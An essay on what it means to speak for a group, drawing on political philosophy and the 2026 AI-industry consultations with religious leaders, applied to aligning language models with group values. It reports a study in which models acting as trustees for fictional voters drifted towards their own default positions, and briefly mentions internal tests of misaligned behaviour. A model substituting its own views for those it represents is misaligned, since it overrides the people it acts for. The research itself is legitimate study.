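# When a group's spokesperson misrepresents its members, and what this means for aligning AI to group values

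## What it means to speak for a group

A developer who wants a language model to answer well for the members of a religion, a people or an online community has to ask someone what those members value. If a Catholic asks a chatbot for advice about contraception, the Church's teaching, the opinion most Catholics hold and the user's own opinion may all differ, and each could be called a Catholic view. A bishop can explain the teaching and a survey can measure the opinion of most Catholics, but neither can settle which view the model should follow. Some AI companies now put such questions to clergy and religious scholars, as Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described in May 2026, and the people they ask end up speaking for others who were not consulted.

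Political philosophers studied that situation long before chatbots existed. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* still frames much of the debate, defined representing as making "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists seven components that almost every account of the idea shares. The three that matter most here are a spokesperson, the people represented, and an audience that takes the spokesperson's words as the group's. The list also includes whatever the spokesperson leaves out, which is easier to forget. A spokesperson need not be a leader, someone with authority or standing inside the group, because an audience may well turn to somebody else.

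### How someone becomes a spokesperson

A legislator may speak for voters because they elected her. Most people who speak for a religion or an ethnic group were not chosen in any comparable way. In *Democracy within, justice without*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021) uses the term informal political representatives ("informal representatives" for short) for people who speak or act for others without having been chosen through a systematic election or selection procedure. She treats formality as a matter of degree and measures it by four features.

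Representatives range from formal to informal, and the most familiar difference is how they are authorised. Elections recur and follow written rules, while a crowd that rallies behind one person authorises them only loosely. Group membership is also more settled in formal cases. The law determines who belongs to a legislator's district, but no register lists everyone who belongs to "Generation Z". Accountability ranges from impeachment and lost elections, which remove people by a known procedure, to protest and disavowal, which may achieve nothing. Formal representatives also work under codified norms such as statutes and bylaws, while informal ones may have no rules to follow.

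Salkin's four measures usually agree, but not always. A Catholic bishop is appointed through a codified procedure and bound by canon law, yet the laity don't choose him and can't remove him. By these measures, his role is quite formal in some respects, but he is barely accountable to the people an outsider would assume he speaks for.

According to Salkin, someone becomes an informal representative when an audience takes her to be speaking for a group, without any formal procedure. In one of Salkin's examples, a tornado has damaged a town's water system, the town is under curfew, and a news crew stops a resident to ask how the neighbours are holding up. Nobody chose this resident, no rule sets out what she owes the neighbours, and she may only have wanted to get home. But once the crew takes her to be speaking for the neighbourhood, she is its informal representative, if only for the length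 of the interview.

Salkin calls what the crew does "audience uptake," and Salkin's *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021) gives four signs of it. An audience may attribute a speaker's statements to the group, regard the speaker as a credible source about the group, rely on the speaker's word for what members want, or invite the speaker to stand in for members when their interests are at stake. Uptake does not require all four, but the more signs are present, the surer one can be that it has occurred.

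One objection is that audiences can mistake someone for a group's representative. Salkin imagines Ambor, a student who was born and raised in Jamaica and came to the United States only recently for college. When her political theory seminar turns to the experience of growing up Black in America, 14 white classmates all look at her, though they know where she comes from. Salkin answers that the classmates are unreasonable to treat Ambor as a representative of Black American students, but they do treat her as one, so what she says next will still shape how they see those students.

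Pretending to accept someone as a group's spokesperson does not make them one, since uptake has to be sincere. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor announced that he had reached a settlement with three little-known Black ministers, none of whom belonged to the association running the boycott. The mayor had already dealt with Martin Luther King as the boycotters' spokesman. On Salkin's reading, the mayor did not believe that the three ministers spoke for Black Montgomerians, but wanted newspaper readers to believe it so that he could stop negotiating with King.

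This account is uncomfortable for a developer, because the developer is the audience. A developer who invites a scholar to explain what Sikhs value, and then writes the answers into training material, makes that scholar a representative of Sikhs whether or not any Sikh agreed to it. Salkin is explicit that uptake is not authorisation, and she accepts that a group may end up with a representative it would never have chosen and cannot remove. Critics call the practice unaccountable, homogenising and worse. She nonetheless defends it, provided that representatives accept certain duties, because groups with little political power may have no other voice.

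A language model can also end up speaking for a group. Salkin writes about people and organisations, but a user who asks a chatbot what Sikhs think and believes the reply shows at least two of her signs of uptake. Some researchers build models specifically to represent people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for individual people in an exercise where humans with differing views look for a consensus.

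### Standing for people and acting for them

Uptake explains how someone becomes a group's spokesperson, but not what doing the job well would involve. Pitkin's distinctions are more useful for that. She separated standing for people from acting for them. A flag or a monarch stands for a nation as a symbol, and the test of a symbol is whether the people it represents accept it. A person can also stand for others by resembling them, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, and the test is how accurate the resemblance is. Acting for people, or substantive representation, is tested by whether what the representative does serves their interests. A Navajo engineer on a company's advisory panel stands for Navajo people descriptively by being Navajo, but she acts for them only if she presses for what is good for them, which an outsider might do better or worse.

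People have long disagreed about whose judgement a representative should use. A delegate carries out the expressed preferences of the people represented, while a trustee follows their own understanding of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate's role with James Madison, who described representative government as the delegation of power to a few citizens elected by the rest. The trustee role's most famous advocate, Edmund Burke, told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

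Pitkin thought that each side captured part of the concept. A representative who only relays messages hardly acts at all, and one who ignores the represented does not act *for* them. Her compromise was that representatives must promote the interests of the people they represent, who have their own judgement, and must act in ways those people do not object to. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has since argued that the dispute conflates three questions: whether a representative aims at the good of everyone or only of some, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how much the threat of sanctions influences what the representative does. Someone can be a delegate in one of these respects and a trustee in another.

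*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models, since superseded, in both roles. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters and gave the models a range of policy proposals. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter in the short and the long run, and the vote went to the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers also recorded each model's default stance, the answer it gave when it was not given a voter to represent.

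On contested issues, weighting the long run heavily moved the votes towards each model's own default. The share of votes that matched the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%. On topics where experts largely agree, the trustee's votes moved towards the experts' view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This could reflect better judgement or the same drift towards the default, because every model's default already matched the experts on those topics. The voters were also fictional, so they could not raise the objections that Pitkin's compromise requires a representative to listen for.

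### How a language model acquires values

Those defaults come from training. A model first learns ways of speaking, reasoning and choosing from a huge amount of human writing. Developers then decide which of these patterns to reinforce.

The standard method starts from human comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it in two steps. Annotators see a question with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

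P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score. Only the gap between the scores matters. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the gap that fits best is about 0.41, and tuning towards high scores then pushes the model towards A for every user. The same 0.41 would result if all 100 annotators leaned slightly towards A, or if 60 firmly favoured it and 40 firmly rejected it. A single score cannot tell a mildly undecided group from a divided one.

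In *Position* (2024), a roadmap for making models reflect differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object that this method fits a model to an "average" human preference and treats disagreement as noise. Some developers have wanted roughly such an average. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026). But the annotators need not be a cross-section of humanity. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the preference labels may come from ordinary annotators, expert raters or other AI systems, and this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

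Written principles are the other main route. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can train later versions. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. A group's values can therefore reach a model through its training text, the comparisons it learns from or the principles its developer writes down. A developer can most easily incorporate a religious leader's statements into the principles and the preferences of thousands of members into the comparisons.

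### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that reflect many people's differing values instead of one averaged set. Sorensen and colleagues divided it into three kinds, and later work has largely kept their division. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the division with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In its hypothetical population, 50% want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

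| Kind | What the model does | Its answer on car-free streets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Sets out all three positions in one reply |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective it receives | Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, reasons from that priority |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Over many runs, gives the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time |

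Each kind of pluralism requires someone to make a decision. For an Overton answer, named after the "Overton window" (the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time), someone must decide which views are reasonable. A window that is too wide falsely presents fringe positions as equal to mainstream ones. For a steerable model, someone must choose which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label can portray the people it covers as more alike than they are. For a distributional model, someone must choose a target population at the start, and the model repeats that population's common opinions even where they are harmful. Distributional pluralism is also the closest of the three to Pitkin's descriptive representation, because both are judged only by how accurately the representative resembles the group.

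Much of the argument about groups concerns group-level alignment, in which a developer fits a model to a nationality, a religion or a community. Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim of group-level alignment has to specify whose preferences define success. In their hypothetical example, two subgroups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one and 20% of the other say yes. A model that reverses these two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of the whole group says yes, but its prediction for each subgroup is wrong by 60 percentage points.

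### Four views

Philosophers and AI researchers give four broad answers to the question of whose word a developer should take about a group's values. The first is to defer to the group's recognised leaders, accepting what they say it values because they say it. The second is to distrust those leaders, who can use their position to silence dissenters, meaning members who stay in the group but reject a position that others attribute to it. The third is to learn the group's values statistically from data about its members, without a spokesperson. The fourth is to keep the members distinct and not give the group a single voice.

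## The case for deferring to a group's recognised leaders

A developer that interviews an imam, compares his answers with what else it knows and then decides for itself has consulted him but not deferred to him. There are good reasons to defer to leaders for some groups and some questions, though few people would recommend it for all of them.

### Values that need an interpreter

Many values come from a tradition's texts and institutions, which take training to interpret. Whether Jewish law lets a hospital patient use a lift on the Sabbath depends on sources and precedents that a rabbi spends years learning to read. A survey could establish how many Jews would take the lift, but not whether the law permits it.

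Some scholars Anthropic consulted in 2026 gave it this kind of help. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches the ethics of AI at Ben Gurion University in Israel, told The Indian Express that he had sent the company a 35-page critique of Claude's constitution from his tradition's perspective. He argued that nobody can reduce morality to a list of rules, and asked whose values Anthropic had in mind when it tried to cultivate human-like qualities in a model.

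Training also helps people notice what a document leaves out. In *Can AI be a tool for virtue*, Courtney Mares reported from a March 2026 conference in Rome where Father Jean Gové, who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, read parts of Anthropic's guidelines for Claude aloud. The company wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" but prefers not to define those words. The audience of Thomists, who follow the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, laughed. Gové complained that the guidelines leave Claude with no definition of the good. A questionnaire sent to ordinary Catholics would probably have missed this objection.

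The argument is strongest where a tradition has an office that can settle what it teaches, as the Catholic Church does. It is weaker where qualified interpreters disagree, as Sunni schools of law and rabbis do, because a developer must still use its own judgement to choose between them. Interpreters are also trained in what the tradition teaches, which may differ from what its members think.

### A group's right to choose who speaks

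In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a group's control over its own affairs on the basis of individuals' freedom to associate on whatever terms they accept, without supposing that groups have special rights. If people choose to live under a council of elders, outsiders who dislike the council have no standing to reorganise it, provided that members are free to leave. The choice of a spokesperson seems to be one of the terms on which people associate. A company that passes over the elders and asks a more congenial member to explain the community therefore interferes, in a small way, with an arrangement that the members have accepted.

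That is far from a case for deference, though. Kukathas argues that outsiders should leave a group alone, and a developer can do that without believing everything the elders say. His argument also depends heavily on members' freedom to leave, which women and religious dissenters in a close community may have only formally.

The philosopher Charles Taylor gives a reason to think that individual preferences can miss some values altogether. He argued in *Irreducibly Social Goods* that part of the value of a culture or a language can't be divided into separate benefits to each person. The benefit of a flood wall can be divided among the houses it keeps dry, but a language is valuable partly because of what people can say and do in it together.

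Suppose that the French speakers in a Montreal office find English slightly more convenient in each meeting. French could disappear from the office even though a record of their choices would show that each one satisfied their preferences. Taylor, who comes from Quebec, thought that a society could legitimately act together to keep its language alive. To do so, it needs institutions with leaders. A survey could ask people whether they want French to survive, which weakens the case for relying on leaders to find out what people value. But an elected government can commit the speakers to a plan for keeping the language, which a survey can't do.

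### Groups with no other voice

Some groups have no good survey against which to check a leader's word. Much of Salkin's defence of informal representatives rests on groups that elected politicians ignore. A legislator who takes up the cause of people on sex-offender registers risks losing her seat, a risk that an informal representative does not face. Rigoberta Menchú made the Guatemalan government aware of Indigenous communities' interests, and could carry messages in both directions because she spoke Spanish and K'iche'. In South Africa, the movement Abahlali baseMjondolo has put shack dwellers' case to the courts. Salkin adds that a representative can make people aware that they are a group, as labour organisers have long done, and can negotiate for them.

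Most of this also applies to AI. A people of a few thousand will supply very little of the text a model learns from and probably none of the annotators who compare its answers. A developer that waits for representative data may never get it. Someone who knows both the community and the company can at least tell the company that the group exists and what it cares about.

The argument that leaders can negotiate for their group applies less well to AI. Martin Luther King could bargain with the city of Montgomery because thousands of people were refusing to ride its buses, but an elder or a priest who negotiates with an AI company usually has nothing to withhold. The whole case for deferring to leaders also assumes that the alternative is hearing from no one in the group, so it weakens once the developer has a practical way to ask the members.

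### Shared experience

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) gave a "contingent yes" to the question in her title, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* She defended what Pitkin called descriptive representation and named four contexts in which disadvantaged groups gain from it.

Two of the contexts concern the quality of discussion. Where a group mistrusts outsiders, its members communicate better with a representative who is one of them. Where a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has yet turned them into familiar political positions, a representative who shares its members' experience can work out what the group would want when a new issue comes up. The other two concern the group's standing. If a group has a history of political subordination, having members in office changes ideas about who is able to rule. If a group sees little legitimacy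 in the political system, having members in office can strengthen its attachment to that system.

A 1993 US Senate vote shows how an uncrystallized interest can surface. The United Daughters of the Confederacy wanted to renew a design patent for an emblem containing a Confederate flag, and a majority of senators first voted in favour. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, explained to the Senate what the flag meant to the descendants of enslaved people. The Senate then reversed its decision by 75 votes to 25. No party platform had mentioned the patent, and a senator who relied on polls of Black voters would have found nothing about it.

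New technology constantly produces issues like this. Five years ago, few religious communities had a settled position on whether a chatbot should pray with a user or speak in the voice of a dead parent. A member with good judgement may well see what is at stake before anyone has written a survey question about it.

The "yes" remains contingent because descriptive representation has drawbacks. According to Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers*, the main one is that it draws citizens' attention to a legislator's background and away from her ability and desire to make good policy. A smaller drawback is that it uses money that could have gone to something else worthwhile. The essays in *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes* also discuss the worry that the practice essentialises women by treating them as though they shared one nature. Mansbridge concludes in *Contingent Yes Revisited*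 (2023) that the effort people put into descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

Mansbridge's argument favours people with the relevant experience, which a group's leaders may lack. Salkin cites Ella Baker's complaint about the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, whose leaders often spoke for Black Southerners. Baker said they campaigned for the ballot and for access to public accommodations while ignoring sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare. Anyone following Mansbridge's advice would have asked sharecroppers themselves what they needed.

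### Indigenous control of data

Indigenous peoples have gone further than most groups in turning claims to self-government into rules about data. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The earlier FAIR principles guided researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but did not specify who would benefit from the reuse. Under "authority to control", Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies decide how others may use data about them and how those data represent them.

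Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five local iwi (tribes), has applied similar ideas to speech technology. In 2018 it persuaded roughly 2,500 people to record some 300 hours of the Māori language in ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It refused to give the data to outside companies. Its licence is based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and requires that Māori benefit from any use. Te Hiku had something valuable to withhold because it held the whole collection, whereas a single speaker's recording would have been worth almost nothing to a technology company. However, it answers to five iwi and can't give permission on behalf of all Māori.

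The phrase "Indigenous leaders" covers people with very different kinds of authority. The Navajo Nation has an elected president and council, courts, and membership rules. Its 2002 moratorium on genetic research was a government decision, and no laboratory could rightly treat the consent of a few Navajo volunteers as overriding it. By Salkin's measures, such a government is a formal representative. A respected healer or a well-known activist may know more about Navajo values than anyone on the council, but a developer should treat what they say as expert testimony, since nobody has given them the power to decide.

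Elections don't always settle who the recognised leaders are. In British Columbia, several elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en people signed agreements with the builders of the Coastal GasLink pipeline, while hereditary chiefs opposed it and claimed authority over the wider territory. The elected councils got their form from a Canadian statute, the Indian Act. A company that wanted to defer to the Wet'suwet'en first had to decide whose recognition counted, and an AI developer would face the same choice.

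### The 2026 consultations

The AI companies' talks with religious thinkers have been much looser than this. On 30 and 31 March 2026, Anthropic hosted 15 Christians at its San Francisco headquarters, including Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who runs the organisation AI and Faith. His account for AI and Faith, *Near the Room Where it Happens*, describes the guests as scholars of theology, ethics and philosophy. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*, which relays a Washington Post report, describes them as leaders from Catholic and Protestant churches, academia and business.

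A theologian may know a tradition thoroughly without having any authority in it, and the invitation process did little to distinguish guests who had authority from those who only had knowledge. Cootsona's invitation came by email, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, and Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, got his through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names.

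A wider meeting in late April included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and a Baha'i, described a two-day gathering at Anthropic that month in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026). Rabbis, Buddhist teachers and investors were there. In May Anthropic put the total at more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, without listing them.

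Some of the people Anthropic spoke to hold high office. El Observador's *Anthropic reúne en secreto a rabinos, curas y teólogos* reports that Christopher Olah, the co-founder behind the effort, had private talks with an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and with the cardinal archbishop of Chicago. The article summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with 20 participants and one co-founder. Olah had also met Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture department who is named in the acknowledgements of Claude's constitution. Tighe said in Rome Reports' *Claude, la IA... ¿cristiana?* that the meeting was informal and that Olah had wanted a Catholic perspective.

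El Observador also reports that participants signed confidentiality agreements, which barred them from sharing unpublished research. According to Playtech's *Cei de la Anthropic, compania care dezvoltă Claude, s-au întâlnit cu zeci*, a Romanian summary of the same investigation, Anthropic says it later lifted the restrictions. Such agreements need not stop a rabbi from telling his congregation what he told the company, and Navon has described his critique to the press. But the March meeting also followed the Chatham House Rule, which let Cootsona report what people said but not who was there, so a Presbyterian who disliked the advice would have had trouble finding out who gave it.

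OpenAI joined Anthropic at a separate event in New York, the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) covered in early May. The organiser was the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group founded in 2018 to engage religious leaders on problems such as extremism and child protection. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the alliance wants shared ethical standards and planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

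None of this amounts to deference, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. It said in its May statement that the work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview". It says it wants careful thinking about how good character forms, and its one published example fits that description. In a session on neuroscience and character, scholars repeatedly discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and Anthropic reported markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests. It gave no figures, and had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing. The company tested the scholars' suggestion and judged the result by its own measures, as it might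 have done with an engineer's suggestion.

When a religious authority took a clear position that Anthropic disliked, the company did not simply accept it. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, dismisses the idea of artificial consciousness, which Anthropic's leaders regard as an open question. *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Christopher Hale, 2026) relays the New York Times' report that Christopher Olah saw an advance copy and proposed withdrawing from the launch because of this passage. He did attend, on 25 May, and in *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026) he asked for continued "discernment" about what AI models are.

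In the same speech, he said he wanted religious voices because every leading AI lab works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, so it needs critics those pressures can't influence. That is a good reason to listen to a cardinal, but an equally good reason to listen to an independent-minded atheist who represents no group.

Deferring to several traditions at once may not be possible. Cootsona recounts an earlier discussion about how Claude should answer a user in such despair that they might harm themselves. A Catholic proposed reminding the user that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker said that the problem is attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone suggested training Claude to integrate the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. A steerable model might give the Catholic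 answer to Catholics and the Buddhist answer to Buddhists, but a person in despair may not have mentioned a religion.

### Criticism of the consultations

Some critics think the meetings are mostly for show. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, saw "some aspect of PR" in the New York roundtable. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, called such talks "at best a distraction" from questions of regulation and power. Green, who attended Anthropic's meetings, rejects the charge of "ethics washing" and believes the company is sincere, though he says the participants wondered what anyone would do with their advice. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives mean what they say, and would rather look at what they do and at their business incentives. That seems the better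 test, because even sincere executives can choose unrepresentative guests, and the guests have no way to make them act.

Another criticism concerns the idea of religion behind the invitations. In The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religion as a rule book from which a company can extract moral principles. He says this view suits scriptural religions, above all the Abrahamic ones. Using it to train AI could favour those traditions and distort others whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. Anthropic can fairly answer that it asked how character is formed, not for a list of rules. Keane's point still limits the argument from interpretation, because someone trained to interpret texts is a poor guide to a religion practised mainly through ritual and relationships.

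Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries about how AI will combine different traditions after the meetings. He says living traditions learn from one another gradually and organically, while AI often "throws it all together" and makes sense of none of it. The result could drift towards a bland middle or towards Western religion. A developer could avoid this mixing by deferring to each tradition separately on its own questions, but it would then have to know where each tradition begins and ends and who may speak for it. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the study of religion, points out that the people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not regard them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived.

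## The case against: leaders who silence dissenting members

Outsiders who treat a leader as the voice of a group may also give that leader more power within it. Critics of deference worry about this more than about leaders who are wrong, because members can correct an honest mistake once it is discovered, unless the leader has enough power to stop them.

Critics argue that when a government, a newspaper or a company chooses one person to consult about a group, that person gains influence over the group's members, because those who want a grant or a hearing have to go through them. The leader can use this influence to define what the group values and to discourage disagreement, sometimes just by calling it disloyal. Members who disagree keep quiet, and outsiders take their silence for agreement. If the outsiders later check whether they chose well, they will hear fewer objections than they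 did the first time.

No single author is responsible for the whole argument, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

### Minorities within minorities

*Internal Minorities and Their Rights*, a mid-1990s essay by the philosopher Leslie Green, discusses weaker subgroups inside a minority, such as women in a religious community or gay members of an ethnic one. Liberals protect minorities because a majority can use its numbers against them. Green pointed out that a minority can do the same to its own weaker members, who then have to fear both the majority in the wider society and the one in their own group. He warned that a society could become a "mosaic of tyrannies" if it ignores these members.

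Dissent can be silenced even when leaders mean well. A small group bargaining with a large one does better if it looks united, so its members have sensible reasons to keep their disagreements private. The political theorist Margaret Moore adds that the majority tends to read any dissent within the smaller group as a sign that it need not compromise. Derrick Bell, a civil rights lawyer, faced this pressure when he argued in 1976 that the NAACP's campaign to desegregate schools was neglecting what many Black parents wanted for their children. He later wrote that he had broken an unwritten commandment, "Thou shalt not publicly criticize". The pressure to keep quiet may therefore be greatest in the groups that outsiders have most often ignored and now most want to hear from.

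In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin described a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. She objected to states that let self-proclaimed leaders, nearly always men, negotiate for everyone in their group. Her best example came from France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in more than one wife. Reporters eventually interviewed the wives, who said polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in a crowded French flat. The government could have learned this years earlier by asking them. Okin concluded that women should be fully represented in any negotiation over group rights, especially younger women, since older women often help enforce the rules they grew up under.

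### When the law takes the leaders' side

A state can do more than listen to a group's leaders and give them legal authority over members. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, calls the result the "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". A policy that makes a minority more equal to the majority can leave some of the minority's members worse off, in severe cases cancelling their rights as citizens. She finds the clearest examples in family law. Religious communities use marriage rules to settle who belongs, much as states use citizenship law, and the same rules often decide who keeps the house and the children after a divorce.

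One of her cases concerns a girl in Israel whose Muslim parents had never married. Her mother asked a sharia court to make the father pay support. The court held that under Muslim law he was not legally the father, and suggested that she try a civil court. The civil court said only a sharia court could rule on a Muslim child's paternity. The Supreme Court accepted the sharia court's ruling on paternity but let the girl claim support under a secular law that covers all parents. Without that law, she would have had no court to go to, solely because of the community she was born into.

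Shachar also thinks Okin underestimates women who stay loyal to a patriarchal culture, whom Okin tends to portray as too thoroughly socialised to see their own situation. Shachar replies that many of these women both value their membership and suffer from it, and that some stay because they have no money or work outside the group. For the same reason, she rejects Kukathas's reliance on members' freedom to leave.

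Madhavi Sunder, in *Cultural dissent*, extends the complaint beyond women and minorities. She argues that American law recognises diversity between cultures but not within them, so it protects a culture by helping its leaders exclude members who want to change it. She mentions gay Irish-Americans who wanted to march in a St Patrick's Day parade under their own banner. In 1995 the US Supreme Court let the parade's organisers in Boston exclude them. Five years later it let the Boy Scouts expel a gay assistant scoutmaster, largely accepting the organisation's account of what Scouting stood for. According to UC Davis' *Law Should Protect Dissent Within Cultural Groups*, Sunder thinks members are left to choose between belonging without any right to contest the culture's meaning and having equality in the larger society without belonging.

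Cultures have usually changed because some members broke the rules and others eventually did the same. Sunder's main worry is that a court order can stop this process in a way that disapproving neighbours can't. But a judge who ordered the organisers to accept the banner would also have been choosing between two versions of what it means to be Irish, so courts can't stay entirely out of such disputes once someone brings them a case.

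### How people get into the room

A spokesperson can be unrepresentative without having silenced anyone. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls a phone call with a journalist, Helen. She offered him a story she had been planning to write, because he is Black and she is not. She had a poor, segregated neighbourhood in mind, but Táíwò had never lived in one. His parents had entered the United States from Nigeria under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into advanced classes, then university, then a professorship. He says that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and Helen would probably never have been on the phone.

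Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for the control of a group's political agenda and resources by its most advantaged members. Deferring to whichever members are in the room can add to elite capture even when everybody means well, because the traits that got them there often set them apart from the people they are supposed to represent. Táíwò objects to taking for granted who gets into the room, though he accepts that deferring to the person there may be better than the older habit of ignoring the group, and that this person may know more than anyone else present.

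The guest list for Anthropic's March meeting had this problem. Most believers lack the contacts, the fluent English or the free time to attend a two-day meeting in San Francisco. A theologian who has all three may give good advice but does not represent them well.

Táíwò would rather outsiders built new ways of finding things out. When the tap water in Flint, Michigan, became discoloured and foul-smelling in 2014, state officials insisted it was safe. Residents worked with scientists, gave their neighbours sample kits and showed that the official figures were wrong. The emergency manager who oversaw the change of water supply was Black, like many of the people who drank the water. Mansbridge values shared identity in a representative, but it did not help the residents here.

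### Why silence proves so little

The economist Timur Kuran named the last part of the critics' argument "preference falsification", misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he reasoned that people who speak in public care about the eventual decision, their reputation, and the satisfaction of saying what they really think. One person's voice seldom changes the decision, so someone with a job or a marriage at stake may sensibly side with the leader in public and disagree in private.

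Kuran also showed that the amount of open dissent can be a very bad guide to the amount of private dissent. Suppose that ten members of a congregation all think, contrary to their elders, that women should be allowed to preach. The first will say so whatever happens. The second and third will each speak up only after two others have, the fourth after three, the fifth after four, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first member speaks and nobody follows, so a visitor would think that only one member disagrees with the elders. Now suppose that the second member becomes slightly braver and needs only one other person to go first. She speaks, then the third does, then the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken. No one's opinion has changed and only one member has become braver, but the number of open dissenters has gone from one to ten.

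The more members risk by dissenting, the less their silence shows that they agree. Suppose a visitor thinks a given member is equally likely to agree or disagree with the elders, and then hears no complaint from that member. If 20% of those who disagree would keep quiet, the visitor should now put the chance of agreement at 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. If 90% would keep quiet, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, and the visitor has learned almost nothing. The group loses information too. Cass Sunstein argues in *Conformity and Dissent* that people who follow others deprive everyone else of what they know and believe by not disclosing it.

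Critics can abuse this idea. Anyone who dislikes what a community says can claim that its members secretly disagree, and no amount of public agreement will count against the claim. The claim is worth little without independent evidence, such as a secret ballot that gives a different result from a show of hands.

### Booker T. Washington in Atlanta

In September 1895 Booker T. Washington, who led a Black college in Tuskegee, Alabama, spoke to a racially mixed audience at an exposition in Atlanta. He said the wisest Black people understood that "the agitation of questions of social equality is the extremest folly", and he pledged that Black people would patiently help white Southerners. Salkin uses the speech to illustrate audience uptake, in which listeners treat a speaker as representing a group. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced Washington as a representative of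 "Negro civilization", and Presidents Roosevelt and Taft later asked him for advice on race.

This recognition gave him much power over other Black Americans. The two presidents consulted him about which Black candidates to appoint to federal jobs, and white philanthropists asked him which Black colleges deserved their money. He also secretly subsidised Black newspapers. An editor or college president who attacked him risked losing a lot. In 1903, the newspaper editor William Monroe Trotter disrupted one of his speeches in Boston and went to jail for a month.

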